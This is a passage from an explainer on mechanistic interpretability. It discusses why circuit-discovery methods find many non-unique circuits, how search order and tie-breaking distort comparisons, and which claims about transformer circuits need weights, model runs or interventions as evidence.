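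Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose six paths each add 1 to the right answer's lead, while something else subtracts 2.5. Any three of the six are enough to keep the answer, so there are 20 smallest circuits, and each shares no paths with one of the others. The path expansion is the same for all 20, and we have to choose among them only when we discard paths and check whether the answer stays the same.

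A stricter goal can make repeated searches find more similar circuits. Chen and colleagues ran another search method several times with two different goals. When the circuit only had to pick the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. They regard the higher agreement as a side effect of preserving predictions unrelated to the task. The difference could equally mean that choosing between two names is too weak a test to identify a mechanism.

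Two other papers also find that circuits are not unique, but they differ on how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the finding in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and, as its title indicates, treats different circuits as compatible with a single mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. It finds that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when confidence is high.

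Assigning credit to smaller units does not necessarily give better evidence about how a model performs a task in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studies five models and compares circuits made of whole components with circuits made of neurons. The component circuits recur from one example to the next, but those for different tasks share most of the same MLP layers. The neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary from example to example.

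### How the method shapes the circuit

Some of the variation comes from details that have nothing to do with the model. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, has to visit the heads of a layer in some order. Chen and colleagues changed only this order and got noticeably different circuits. A gradient method gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences.

Comparing circuits can also introduce errors. For example, the way software breaks ties between heads can produce misleading evidence of a shared circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to choose the next step in short logic proofs. They listed the ten highest-scoring heads in the circuits of a dense model and of one with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap between the lists was 0.67, where 1 means identical.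 Many heads had tied scores, and the software took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

Other findings were more reliable. Repeating the extraction didn't change which training conditions produced larger or smaller circuits. In one sparse model, Sheng and Fu also removed the components that were in a circuit for combined proof steps but not in the circuits for the single steps. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single steps stayed at 99.5% or more. This supports a claim about what the removed components do, even if another method would have produced a different circuit.

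Searching for a small set of weights can also create abilities that the model never used. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) searched for weights and connections that let speech models recognize sounds. In one model, 7.6% of the weights identified vowels with 89.2% accuracy, while the full model with a trained classifier reached 79.8%. The same search in a network with random weights reached 77.3%, on a task with 15 possible answers.

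Wei and colleagues take the gap between 89.2% and 77.3% as evidence that the search recovers something the model learned. That seems fair, but the search reached most of that accuracy without any learned weights. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so a set of weights that performs a task may not be the set the model relies on.

### Which claims need which evidence

We can work out from the weights alone what a connection would do. The OV table shows that head 1 adds 2 to B's logit on any prompt where it attends fully to A. If the product of one head's output matrix and another's value matrix is zero, we also know that the first head can't directly affect the second's values. A large product is weaker evidence that it does affect them, because the product may come from interference between features that never occur together.

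Describing what a model did on a particular input requires running the model on that input. For example, calculating the value 1.6 requires the attention weight of 0.8, which comes from running the model on "A B". Claims about typical behavior require testing many prompts, and they hold only for text similar to those prompts.

Statements about what the model depends on need an intervention, since other components may compensate and attention may shift.

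| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Head 1 would add 2 to B's logit if it attended fully to A | Weights |
| Two neurons have no direct connection | Weights |
| A added 1.6 to B's logit through head 1 on this prompt | Weights and one run of the model |
| A head usually copies names | Weights and many prompts |
| The model needs this head to choose "Mary" | Removing or replacing the head's output |
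| These components are enough for the task | Removing everything else, including in harmful combinations |
| This is the only circuit for the task | A search for alternatives |

A claim about one weight can belong in the table if it describes a specific change. Setting head 1's W_V entry to zero lowers B's logit from 2.6 to 1, however we scale the matrices. Setting the W_O entry on the same path to zero has the same effect, so this result gives neither weight a larger share of the credit. In a head with more dimensions, the effect of zeroing one entry also depends on the basis, unless something like sparsity has fixed one.

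The last row is the hardest to satisfy, because a search may fail to find another circuit even when one exists. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the rule they used to select the circuit, the threshold, how they broke ties, and how much overlap random selection would have produced.
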